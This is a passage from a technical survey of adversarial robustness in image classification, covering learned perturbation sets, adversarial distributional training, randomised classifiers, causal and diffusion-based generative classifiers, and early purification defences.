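A label transition matrix describes how noise affects labels, but not the noise itself. MAN, like adversarial training, takes its noise from a norm ball, the set of all changes up to a fixed size. The ball is easy to define but represents many real changes poorly. For example, brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range adds 0.1 to every pixel value. This is more than three times the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, and its $\ell_2$ length of 5.5 is 11 times the usual $\ell_2$ budget. A person still recognises the picture immediately. Strong blur, fog and shadows also lie outside the ball, while many speckled patterns that no camera would produce lie inside it.

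### Learning the set from examples

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the set from pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other. A generator $g$ takes the original image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, called the code, and produces an altered image. Limiting the length of the code defines the set:

$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

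The budget $\varepsilon$ now limits the code instead of the pixels. An attacker searches for the worst image in the set by running PGD on the code, backpropagating through the generator. A defender can use the same search in adversarial training.

The generator is one part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks trained together. The encoder sees the original $x$ and the altered image $\tilde x$, and outputs a bell curve $q$ over codes. The prior network sees only $x$ and outputs its own bell curve $p$. The decoder, which is the generator $g$, takes $x$ and a code drawn from $q$ and tries to reproduce $\tilde x$. Training maximises

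$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reproduction. The second, the KL divergence, penalises the encoder when its bell curve differs from the one the prior predicts from $x$ alone. Since the decoder already has the original, the code only needs to describe the change. After training, the defender discards the encoder and measures each code's distance from the centre of the prior's bell curve, in units of that curve's spread.

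Wong and Kolter define two properties that make such a set useful. The first, the necessary subset property, requires the set to contain a close approximation of every real altered image, so that a worst-case search does not miss real changes. The second, sufficient likelihood, requires randomly drawn codes to give real altered images a high probability, so that random samples make good training images. The set of all images satisfies the first property but is too large to be useful. It does poorly on the second because a distribution spread over all images gives each one very little probability.

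They prove that good training produces both properties. Suppose the reconstruction term reaches at least $R$, and the KL divergence is at most $\frac12\sum_i K_i$, where $K_i$ limits the contribution of code number $i$. Then a set with radius

$$\varepsilon=Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}$$

contains an image whose squared distance from $\tilde x$ is at most $-(2R+m\log 2\pi)/(1-\alpha)$. Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, $r$ is the radius that holds a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard bell curve, and $B$ depends on the $K_i$. At the theoretical optimum this distance is zero. A similar theorem limits the average error of random samples, but its bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with $r$ and the $K_i$.

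These guarantees are loose in practice, and the measured results are better evidence. For image corruptions, the average KL divergence was 69.3, which makes the square root at least about 11.8. That exceeds 10.2, the largest radius in the robustness tests. The theorems also cover only changes that the autoencoder reproduces well, so they give no assurance about kinds missing from the data.

### Results on corruptions and lighting

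For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained the autoencoder on twelve severe corruptions, including types of blur, weather and digital damage, and held back three others for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last two columns, an attacker searches the learned set for the worst image. The set's radii, 3.9 and 10.2, are the median and 75th percentile of the code lengths for real corruptions.

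| Training | Clean images | Twelve known corruptions | Three held-back corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
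| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Adversarial training on the learned set lowers clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. The results on held-back corruptions are the most convincing, because they do not depend on the generator. Nearly all the benefit there comes from random sampling, since searching for the worst case adds only 0.3 points. The worst-case search matters more in the last two columns, but those attacks use the same generator as the training, so they do not show how the classifier would fare against an attacker with a better model of fog.

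The lighting experiment used about a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and the classifier had to label the material at each point in the picture. Under varied lighting, training on the real photographs gave 45.2% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training on the learned set. Under worst-case lighting at the largest radius, training on the photographs gave 27.1% and adversarial training on the learned set gave 35.4%. A defender who expects ordinary changes of light would therefore do better to train on the photographs.

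### Training against a distribution of noise

A defender can also learn how likely each change is. In adversarial distributional training (ADT), Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, give every training image its own probability distribution $p_i$ over noise inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The inner maximisation chooses the distribution:

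$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\},\qquad H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[\log p(\delta)\big].$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best choice would put all the probability on the single worst perturbation, because an average cannot exceed its largest value, and ADT would become ordinary adversarial training. Suppose there are only two perturbations, with losses of 2.0 and 1.9. With $\lambda=0$, the first gets all the probability. With $\lambda=0.1$, the optimal weights are proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$, which gives 73% and 27%, so the classifier trains on both.

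The aim is to stop the classifier from fitting one attack, which can leave it vulnerable to others. For example, feature scattering, one of the comparison methods, kept 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 37.40% when an image counted as an error if any of several attacks succeeded.

The basic version of ADT generates noise as $\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r)$, where $r$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the noise never exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$. For each image, training takes seven gradient steps to adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$, averaging over five samples at each step, and then updates the classifier using noise sampled from the resulting distribution. This takes about five times as long as PGD training. Two faster versions use a second network to generate the noise distribution from the image, so what this network learns from one image can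 carry over to others.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ADT's accuracy was 50.56%, compared with 48.26% for PGD training, where an image counted as an error if any attack succeeded. ADT's faster versions reached about 50%. Its noise was no stronger than PGD's but was more varied. The average $\ell_2$ distance between samples was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD from different random starts. Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to this variety. Robustness rose with $\lambda$ up to a point and then fell.

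The gain was smaller over a better baseline. With the settings of a well-tuned adversarially trained network that used early stopping, the method raised accuracy under 100-step PGD only from 54.20% to 55.01%, and its faster versions gained less than 0.4 points. A 0.8-point gain under PGD is weak evidence for a method that takes five times the computation, because MAN's larger gain under PGD mostly disappeared under AutoAttack.

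*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops the theory of the inner problem. The expected loss is a weighted average, so it is linear in the distribution's weights, however complicated the network. The search can exclude distributions concentrated on a single point and still recover the worst-case loss. But there are infinitely many weights, so a trainer still has to approximate the optimal distribution.

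### Why the order of moves matters

ADT has an advantage over a noise model fitted once to past attacks because it recomputes its distributions as the classifier changes. Suppose a defender has two classifiers and an attacker has two perturbations for some image. The table shows the chance that each classifier labels the image correctly under each perturbation.

| | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
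| Classifier A | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier B | 100% | 0% |

If all past attacks used noise 1, the best response is classifier B, which should be right every time. But an attacker who sees B before choosing will send noise 2, and accuracy will fall to zero. If the defender switches back to A, the attacker will just switch back to noise 1.

The defender does better by tossing a fair coin after the image arrives. Either noise then succeeds half the time. An uneven coin is worse, because if the defender picks A 70% of the time, noise 1 succeeds 70% of the time.

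This protection works only if the attacker cannot predict the coin flip and gets a single try. An attacker who submits the same image five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to remove the randomness by fixing a set of random draws in advance and returning the majority label. Resubmitting the image then doesn't help, but an attacker who learns the draws faces a deterministic classifier again.

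Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved a version of this for classification. They looked for a pure Nash equilibrium, a classifier and an attack that neither side would want to change after seeing the other's choice. In their setting there are two classes, and the attacker pays a penalty, either for each input altered or for the distance moved. The attacker then alters only inputs near the boundary, the defender gains by relabelling the region they land in, and the attack is no longer optimal. No pure equilibrium exists. (Without the penalty, a trivial one can exist.)

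They also proved that randomising can beat any deterministic classifier $h_1$ in this setting. The defender trains a second classifier $h_2$ as the best response to the optimal attack on $h_1$, then uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise. Risk here is the expected error rate minus the attacker's penalty, which has weight $\lambda$. The mixture has a lower worst-case risk than $h_1$ if $\alpha$ is between $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ and 1. In their illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original boundary and seven succeed after adversarial training. Against an even mixture, two attacks always succeed and nine succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5.

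Pinot and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and proved that approximate equilibria always exist. In the table above, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to use each noise half the time. A defender who learned this distribution perfectly would still have no basis for choosing between A and B, because they do equally well against it. If the defender always used A, the attacker could switch to noise 1 and win every time.

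### When randomising helps

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a defence called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). It adversarially trains one network, then trains a second in the ordinary way on attacks against the first. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack when BAT used the first network 80% of the time, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

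The improvement came from a weakness in the attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that PGD on the average loss can miss perturbations that fool one of the classifiers. Suppose moving an input 0.9 units to the right fools one classifier, moving it 0.9 units up fools the other, and the $\ell_2$ budget is 1. The averaged gradient points diagonally, so the attack moves about 0.71 units in each direction and fools neither. Their attack takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. For a pair of ResNet-20 networks trained with BAT, accuracy was 61.1% under adaptive PGD but 40.7% under the new attack. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 45.7% accuracy under PGD. On all five architectures they tried, the mixture was less accurate than the single network.

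Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then found exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under attack, and let $P$ be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. Mixing lowers the error rate if and only if

$$P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

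In that case, an even split is best, and the error rate is $\frac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$. If two classifiers each fail on 50% of images and $P=10\%$, their mixture would fail 45% of the time. At best, mixing two classifiers halves the error rate of the better one.

BAT's second network has no robustness, so $\eta_2=1$. With $\eta_1=0.54$ for the ResNet-20, $P$ would have to exceed 46% of all images, or 84% of those on which the first network fails. That is unlikely, because noise that fools one network often fools others. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own training method produces mixtures about as robust as ensembles that run every network on every image, so the practical benefit of randomising here is that it takes much less computation.

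With only two classes, even the theoretical advantage of randomised classifiers over deterministic ones is limited. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the best linear classifier has an error rate of 1/3 under attack, and a mixture of two linear classifiers reduces it to 1/4. But the paper also proves that for every randomised two-class classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well. The deterministic classifier computes the probability that the randomised one would answer "positive", and answers "positive" if this exceeds a fixed threshold. The randomised classifier's error rate under attack equals the average of the deterministic classifiers' error rates over all thresholds, so at least one threshold does as well as the randomised classifier. This is consistent with Pinot and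 colleagues' theorem because the attacker faces no penalty here.

With more than two classes, randomising a classifier can lower its error rate under attack. Suppose there are three images, each from a different class, and an attacker can move any two of them to a common point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each common point one label, so it can protect only one of the three images, and its error rate is 2/3. If the classifier instead picks between the two possible labels at each common point with equal probability, every image gets the right label half the time, and the error rate is 1/2. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed several distributions in which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error rate. They also identified three conditions that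 the data must meet for randomising to help. The constructed distributions don't show whether collections of photographs meet these conditions to any useful extent.

### Attacks of an unseen kind

An attacker may also use a kind of change that the noise model does not include. Dong and colleagues designed ADT only to resist different attacks within the same $\ell_\infty$ budget. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, including spatial distortions and colour changes, each at 20 strengths. Defences had improved on average, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack. *Auto-ART* found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading CIFAR-10 models across several norms.

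Training on more than one norm does not necessarily help against other kinds of change. *TaFD* (2026) reports that RAMP, a defence designed for several norms, was 24.0% accurate on CIFAR-100 under an $\ell_\infty$ attack and 38.6% under an $\ell_2$ attack. Its accuracy was only 1.3% under a colour attack and 5.4% under a spatial one.

A defender can add the missing attacks to training and minimise either the average loss over all of them or the largest loss. Both options require running every attack on every image. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that need less computation because they pick one attack at a time, some of which favour the attacks to which the model is least robust. It also notes that increasing robustness to one kind of attack can reduce robustness to another. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum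 of Threat Levels* (September 2026) reviews such work and concludes that the gains remain limited.

TaFD tries to avoid the conflict by recognising each kind of attack from its pattern of coarse and fine detail and handling it separately. Its average accuracy over four kinds of attack was 4.3 to 10.7 points higher than the next best method's, but on CIFAR-100 it was only 28.8% with one architecture and 24.7% with another. The method depends on each kind of attack leaving a distinct pattern, so a demanding test would use an attacker who tries to disguise one kind as another.

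Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, assume instead that new attacks will keep appearing and that the defender will have to update the model quickly. Their initial training takes 100 passes through the data, and each update takes ten. Simply training on the new attack makes the model forget some of its robustness to the old ones. To reduce this, they penalise how far an attack can move the model's scores $h(x)$. The penalty comes from a bound on the difference between the losses $\mathcal L_1$ and $\mathcal L_2$ under two attacks, the first being the more damaging:

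$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\ \le\ \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_1(x_i)+s_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

Here $s_1(x_i)$ and $s_2(x_i)$ are the largest $\ell_2$ distances that the first and second attack can move the scores away from $h(x_i)$, $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as $n$ grows. The proof needs a loss that is bounded and has no jumps. Cross-entropy is unbounded, and the plain error rate jumps from 0 to 1, so the bound serves more as motivation for the penalty than as a guarantee.

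In the experiments, models learned to resist $\ell_2$, spatial and colour attacks in sequence. The penalty raised the share of images that survived all of them by 5.48 percentage points. During initial training, penalising the effect of random noise also improved resistance to unseen attacks and took less computation, but preserving resistance to earlier attacks during updates required penalising the effect of adversarial noise. Before a new attack appears, the defender can directly reduce only the known attack's term in the bound, because the other term depends on changes the model has not yet been trained on.

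## Can a generative classifier treat the perturbation as one cause of the image?

Generative classifiers might cope better with unseen attacks, because they learn what the images of each class look like instead of learning a boundary between classes. To label an image, they use Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}.$$

The likelihood $p(x\mid y)$ measures how well class $y$ explains the image $x$. If all classes are equally common, the classifier chooses the class with the highest likelihood.

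Likelihoods can also show that no class explains the image. In an illustration from *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, an ordinary classifier gives an unrelated picture probabilities of 0.42 for "cat" and 0.58 for "dog", similar to those it gives a picture that fits both. The generative classifier's likelihoods are about 6 for the picture that fits both and below 0.02 for the unrelated one.

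A generative classifier can model the data perfectly and still have almost no robustness. Bayes' rule does not guarantee the hoped-for result, that an attacker would have to make a dog really look like a frog. In the earlier made-up data, where one class is very slightly brighter than the other, a classifier that knew both distributions exactly would decide by the average brightness, which an attacker can easily reverse.

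### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a generative classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They call the method analysis by synthesis (ABS). They trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit, so that decoder $G_c$ turns a short code $z$ into a picture of digit $c$. ABS then searches for the code that best explains the input:

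$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2-K(z)\Big],$$

where $K(z)$ penalises unusual codes. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. An encoder network could estimate the code in one pass, but Schott and colleagues use it only in training because attackers could fool it.

This design allows a simple proof of robustness. Let $d_y$ be the distance from the input to the best picture of the correct digit, and $d_c$ the distance to the best picture of a wrong one. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$ can increase $d_y$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and reduce $d_c$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Leaving $K$ aside, the correct digit still beats $c$ as long as

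$$\varepsilon<\frac{d_c-d_y}{2}.$$

If the distances are 3 and 5, no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the answer to $c$. With $K$ included, the average guaranteed distance on the test set is 0.69. The proof assumes the search finds the closest picture for every digit. Schott and colleagues believe it very nearly does.

The table gives accuracy in percent, counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds. The binarised versions first turn every pixel black or white.

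| Permitted change | Ordinary network | Ordinary, binarised | Mądry and colleagues' network | ABS | ABS, binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| $\ell_2$ length of 1.5 | 8 | 3 | 35 | 80 | 39 |
| $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.3 | 0 | 64 | 88 | 8 | 77 |
| 12 pixels | 19 | 38 | 0 | 78 | 82 |

ABS clearly helps against $\ell_2$ changes and changes to a few pixels. Against $\ell_\infty$ changes, most of the 77% probably comes from binarising, since ABS alone scores 8% and binarising alone raises the ordinary network from 0% to 64%. Binarising suits digits, whose pixels are already nearly black or white, but would ruin most photographs.

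The search also blocks the gradients that standard attacks need, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may make ABS look more robust than it is. They therefore estimated gradients numerically, ran attacks that use only the final label, and designed an attack that moves the image towards the best picture of a wrong digit. ABS kept 85% accuracy in $\ell_2$ under this tailored attack and 83% under a general-purpose one. The tailored attack did no better than the general-purpose one, which suggests that a stronger attack may exist.

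The generative classifier that Tramèr and colleagues broke is related to ABS and also uses variational autoencoders. Its score for each class combined four terms, including how well one decoder rebuilt the input and how well another recovered the label from the latent code. Only the label term differed much between classes, so in effect an ordinary classifier inside the generative model was choosing the labels. Attacking the label term alone reduced accuracy below 5% on both digits and CIFAR-10. ABS has no label term, so the attack does not carry over directly, and Tramèr and colleagues left readers to apply it to other generative classifiers.

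ABS has a more basic limitation on photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it was only 54% accurate without any attack.

### Deep CAMA and the causes of an image

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, add the perturbation to the causes that the model considers. Their deep causal manipulation augmented model (deep CAMA) has a causal graph with three arrows into the image $X$. One comes from the label $Y$, one from $Z$, which covers causes that an attacker cannot change, such as handwriting style, and one from the manipulation $M$, such as a shift or rotation. The corresponding probability model is

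$$p(x,y,z,m)=p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x\mid y,z,m).$$

An attack is an intervention on $M$, written $do(m)$. The attacker sets $M$ from outside, which removes any influence other causes had on it. The process that turns the three causes into an image, $p(x\mid y,z,m)$, stays the same. A model that has learned this process can therefore attribute a strange shift to $M$ rather than to the digit's identity.

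Training and classification work as follows.

1. Train on clean images with $m$ fixed at 0. One network learns to generate the image from $y$, $z$ and $m$, and another learns to estimate $z$.
2. If manipulated images are available, train on those too, estimating $m$ from each image. The trainer only needs to know which images are clean, not what happened to the others.
3. To classify a new image, draw a value of $m$ from the estimate $q(m\mid x)$. For each class $c$, draw several values $z_k$ from $q(z\mid x,c,m)$ and compute the score

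$$\log\sum_k\frac{p(x\mid c,z_k,m)\,p(z_k)\,p(c)}{q(z_k\mid x,c,m)}.$$

4. Optionally, fine-tune on unlabelled test images before classifying them. This adjusts only the networks that handle $m$, making the new images more probable when summed over all classes.

Step 3 divides by $q$ to correct for drawing values of $z$ that already suit the image. Fine-tuning matters most after training on clean images alone, because $m$ is then fixed at 0 and the network that estimates $m$ has nothing to learn from.

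Training an ordinary network on digits shifted in one direction made it worse at handling shifts in the other. Deep CAMA, trained only on clean digits, classified shifted digits slightly better than an ordinary network before fine-tuning and much better afterwards. Fine-tuning on 1% of the shifted test images was enough for this improvement, and fine-tuning on horizontal shifts did not reduce accuracy on vertical ones. In a version trained on shifted digits, setting $m=0$ made the decoder redraw each digit in the centre, which is good evidence that $M$ had captured the shift.

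Deep CAMA was also more accurate than an ordinary network on MNIST under FGSM and PGD, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy by another 20 to 40 percentage points. For colour photographs, Zhang, Zhang and Li used only CIFAR-10's airplanes and frogs, because similar classifiers were less than 50% accurate across all ten classes. Deep CAMA was 88.85% accurate on the clean images, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. Fine-tuning added 5 to 8 points under most attacks, but PGD with a budget of 0.2 defeated it.

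Zhang, Zhang and Li computed these adversarial examples without accounting for the fine-tuning, then let the defence fine-tune on them. An adaptive attacker would look for noise that still fools the classifier after fine-tuning, or submit images that make the fine-tuning itself go wrong.

### Noise that depends on the label and the model

A camera shifts a 3 and an 8 in the same way, but an attacker chooses the noise after looking at the digit and the classifier, so it is questionable whether such noise counts as an intervention on $M$. Zhang, Zhang and Li first describe adversarial attacks as a special kind of intervention on $M$, but later say that their design excludes gradient-based attacks because these depend on the label and the attacked model. They also warn that noise chosen using the label might change the image's true class. This is a concern when the noise budget is large, but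 less so when people cannot see the change.

The attacker does set $M$ from outside, but does so by a rule that takes $Y$, $Z$ and the model's weights $\theta$ into account. The likelihood should then be

$$p(x\mid y)=\iint p(x\mid y,z,m)\,p(z)\,p(m\mid y,z,\theta)\,dz\,dm.$$

Deep CAMA uses $p(m)$ in place of the last factor, which discards evidence about the class. Suppose the model recognises noise designed to make a classifier label an image "frog". Nobody needs to add this noise to a picture of a frog, so recognising it should make "frog" much less likely. Under $p(m)$, however, the noise is equally likely on dogs and frogs, so recognising it provides no evidence about the class.

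An arrow from $Y$ to $M$ would fix that fault, but the dependence on $\theta$ is harder to handle. An attacker can search for noise that makes the model infer $m$ incorrectly, and fine-tuning the model changes which noise works. Even an exact account of how causes produce images does not help if the model infers the wrong causes.

Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, extend deep CAMA and say that white-box noise depends on the label, the input and the weights. But their probability model uses an independent $p(m)$. They train only on clean images, and their training objective omits the network that estimates $m$, even though the classifier draws $m$ from that network at test time. Any robustness is therefore hard to attribute to a learned model of the noise.

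Zhao and colleagues report over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 30-step PGD at a budget of 0.05, and 50% at 0.1. They give the norm as $\ell_2$, for which 0.1 would be only a fifth of the standard budget. Their classifier uses features from VGG, an ordinary image network. Tramèr and colleagues broke another CIFAR-10 classifier that used VGG features by changing each image until its features matched those of an image from another class, which succeeded every time. Zhao and colleagues' classifier also receives the image itself, which might make this attack harder, but they tested only FGSM and PGD.

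### CausalDiff

*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. It describes each image with two codes. $S$ holds the features that determine the label, such as a horse's eyes and ears, and $Z$ holds everything else, such as the colour of its coat. It has no separate $M$, so any adversarial noise that remains in the image should end up in $Z$.

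Training aims to maximise

$$I(S;Y)-I(S;Z)+(1-\lambda)\,I(S,Z;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term makes $S$ predict the label, and the second discourages overlap between $S$ and $Z$. The third combines two opposing aims: the codes should describe the image, but $\lambda$ limits how much detail they keep. Training approximates these two parts separately, using the denoising error for the description and a KL divergence for the limit.

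To classify an image, CausalDiff cleans it with the diffusion model, searches for the $s$ and $z$ that best explain the cleaned image, and predicts the label from $s$ alone. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, from tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The StAdv attack bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours.

| Defence | Clean images | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | StAdv |
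|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 |
| CausalDiff without cleaning | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 |
| Cleaning with an ordinary classifier | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 | 82.23 |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Deep CAMA | 32.19 | 3.38 | 5.53 | 27.54 |

Without cleaning, CausalDiff is about as accurate as adversarial training under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and much more accurate under the other two attacks. Separating the codes seems to help. On artificial data built to match the causal graph, accuracy under a very strong attack was 71.8% with separate codes and 61.4% with one shared code.

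However, the headline 83.01% may overstate CausalDiff's robustness. It is well above the 75.28% of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, and CausalDiff combines random draws with optimisation loops, both of which make standard attacks unreliable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did backpropagate through the whole defence, but without cleaning, accuracy under StAdv was exactly the same as on clean images, which suggests that the attack had no effect. BPDA with 20 averaged random draws also barely worked, leaving accuracy at 88.48%. An attack built specifically for CausalDiff could lower its scores considerably.

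### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model can also classify images without separate codes for their causes. Given a noisy image $x_t$, the noise level $\sigma_t$ and a class $y$, the model returns an estimate of the clean image, $h(x_t,\sigma_t,y)$. Its errors give a lower bound on how well the class explains the image:

$$\log p(x\mid y)\ \ge\ C-\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_t,\sigma_t,y)-x\|_2^2.$$

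Here $w_t$ are fixed weights, and the average is over random noise. A diffusion classifier adds noise to the input, denoises it once for each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest weighted error. The classifier uses the bound in place of the likelihood, so it can pick the wrong class if the bound is tighter for some classes than for others.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that the resulting probabilities cannot change abruptly. If $D$ is the number of values in the image, a perturbation $\delta$ changes any class probability by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, where

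$$L=\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}+\tfrac{2}{\sqrt D}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t T}.$$

$L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. The bound holds because the classifier averages over Gaussian noise, and a small shift in the image changes the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. If the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the label cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of $(p_A-p_B)/(2L)$. Even when $p_A=1$ and $p_B=0$, this radius is only 0.39. The measured average radius was 0.156, less than a third of the standard $\ell_2$ budget.

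Since the proof relies on averaging over noise, using Bayes' rule with a diffusion model is not enough by itself. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, the earlier score-based generative classifier was 95.04% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under AutoAttack. The Robust Diffusion Classifier, which cleans the image before comparing denoising errors, kept 75.67% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. That figure is also uncertain, because the defence combines random draws with an optimisation loop.

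Chen and colleagues combined diffusion classifiers with randomized smoothing to prove larger radii. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The base classifier must therefore label noisy images, so they derived new likelihood bounds for noisy inputs. Their best version first estimates the clean image without being given a class. It then adds more noise, denoises again for each class, and picks the class whose estimates are closest to the first estimate.

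On 512 CIFAR-10 images, a classifier with 91.2% clean accuracy had a certified accuracy of 82.2% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5. The best earlier results in the comparison were 76.6% and 64.6%. At a radius of 1.0, with more smoothing noise, certified accuracy fell to 38.2% and clean accuracy was 77.3%. None of these radii covers the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget, which permits perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74. A radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to about 2.3/255.

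Chen and colleagues estimate that certifying an image this way takes $10^8$ network evaluations with 100 noise levels, and $10^9$ with the 1,000 levels used for the best results. Their stated settings, 10,000 noisy copies and ten classes, give only a tenth of those figures. Even at the lower count, a machine running 10,000 evaluations per second would need almost three hours per image with 1,000 levels. An ordinary classifier labels an image with one evaluation. Using 100 levels reduces certified accuracy at 0.25 only slightly, to 80.7%.

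Plain diffusion classifiers need less computation because they do not use the vote. Chen and colleagues found that the random noise made the errors vary so much that it obscured the differences between classes. Using the same noisy copies for every class cancelled much of this variation, and as few as eight noise levels, or about 80 evaluations per image, were then enough on CIFAR-10 without a loss of accuracy.

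### Larger images

The computation also grows with the number of classes. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues quickly eliminate unlikely classes, then carefully compare the rest. With photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and 1,000 noisy copies of each, certified accuracy was 46.3% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 37.5% for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy was only 54.4%.

Better image generators do not necessarily make better classifiers. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, explains that an overly powerful generator can reproduce images unlike those it was trained on. In a classifier like ABS, a dog model that could also reproduce frogs well would no longer distinguish the two. The thesis also finds that the choice of similarity measure becomes critical for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ABS uses pixel distance, which can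 be large between two photographs of the same dog if their backgrounds differ.

Other work replaces the diffusion model or changes its role. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses an autoregressive image generator instead. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models to supply extra images and guide the features that an ordinary network learns during adversarial training. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without adding computation at test time. According to the paper, competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training.

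## Can adversarial noise be removed before classification?

A generative model can also clean each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The classifier needs no retraining, and a cleaning model trained only on clean images is not tied to any particular attack. Most cleaning methods since 2022 use diffusion models. Their reported robustness was at first higher than that of adversarial training, but it fell as researchers improved the attacks.

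### Early purifiers

The simplest purifier is a denoiser, a network that learns to recover clean images from pairs of attacked and clean ones. Leftover noise can grow inside the classifier, so Fangzhou Liao and co-workers trained a denoiser to reproduce the classifier's high-level features (the values in its last layers) instead of the pixels alone. Before they turned to label transition matrices, Zhou and colleagues looked for features that stay the same under different attacks and rebuilt the image from those. Both methods learn from examples of attacks, so they may fail to remove unfamiliar noise.

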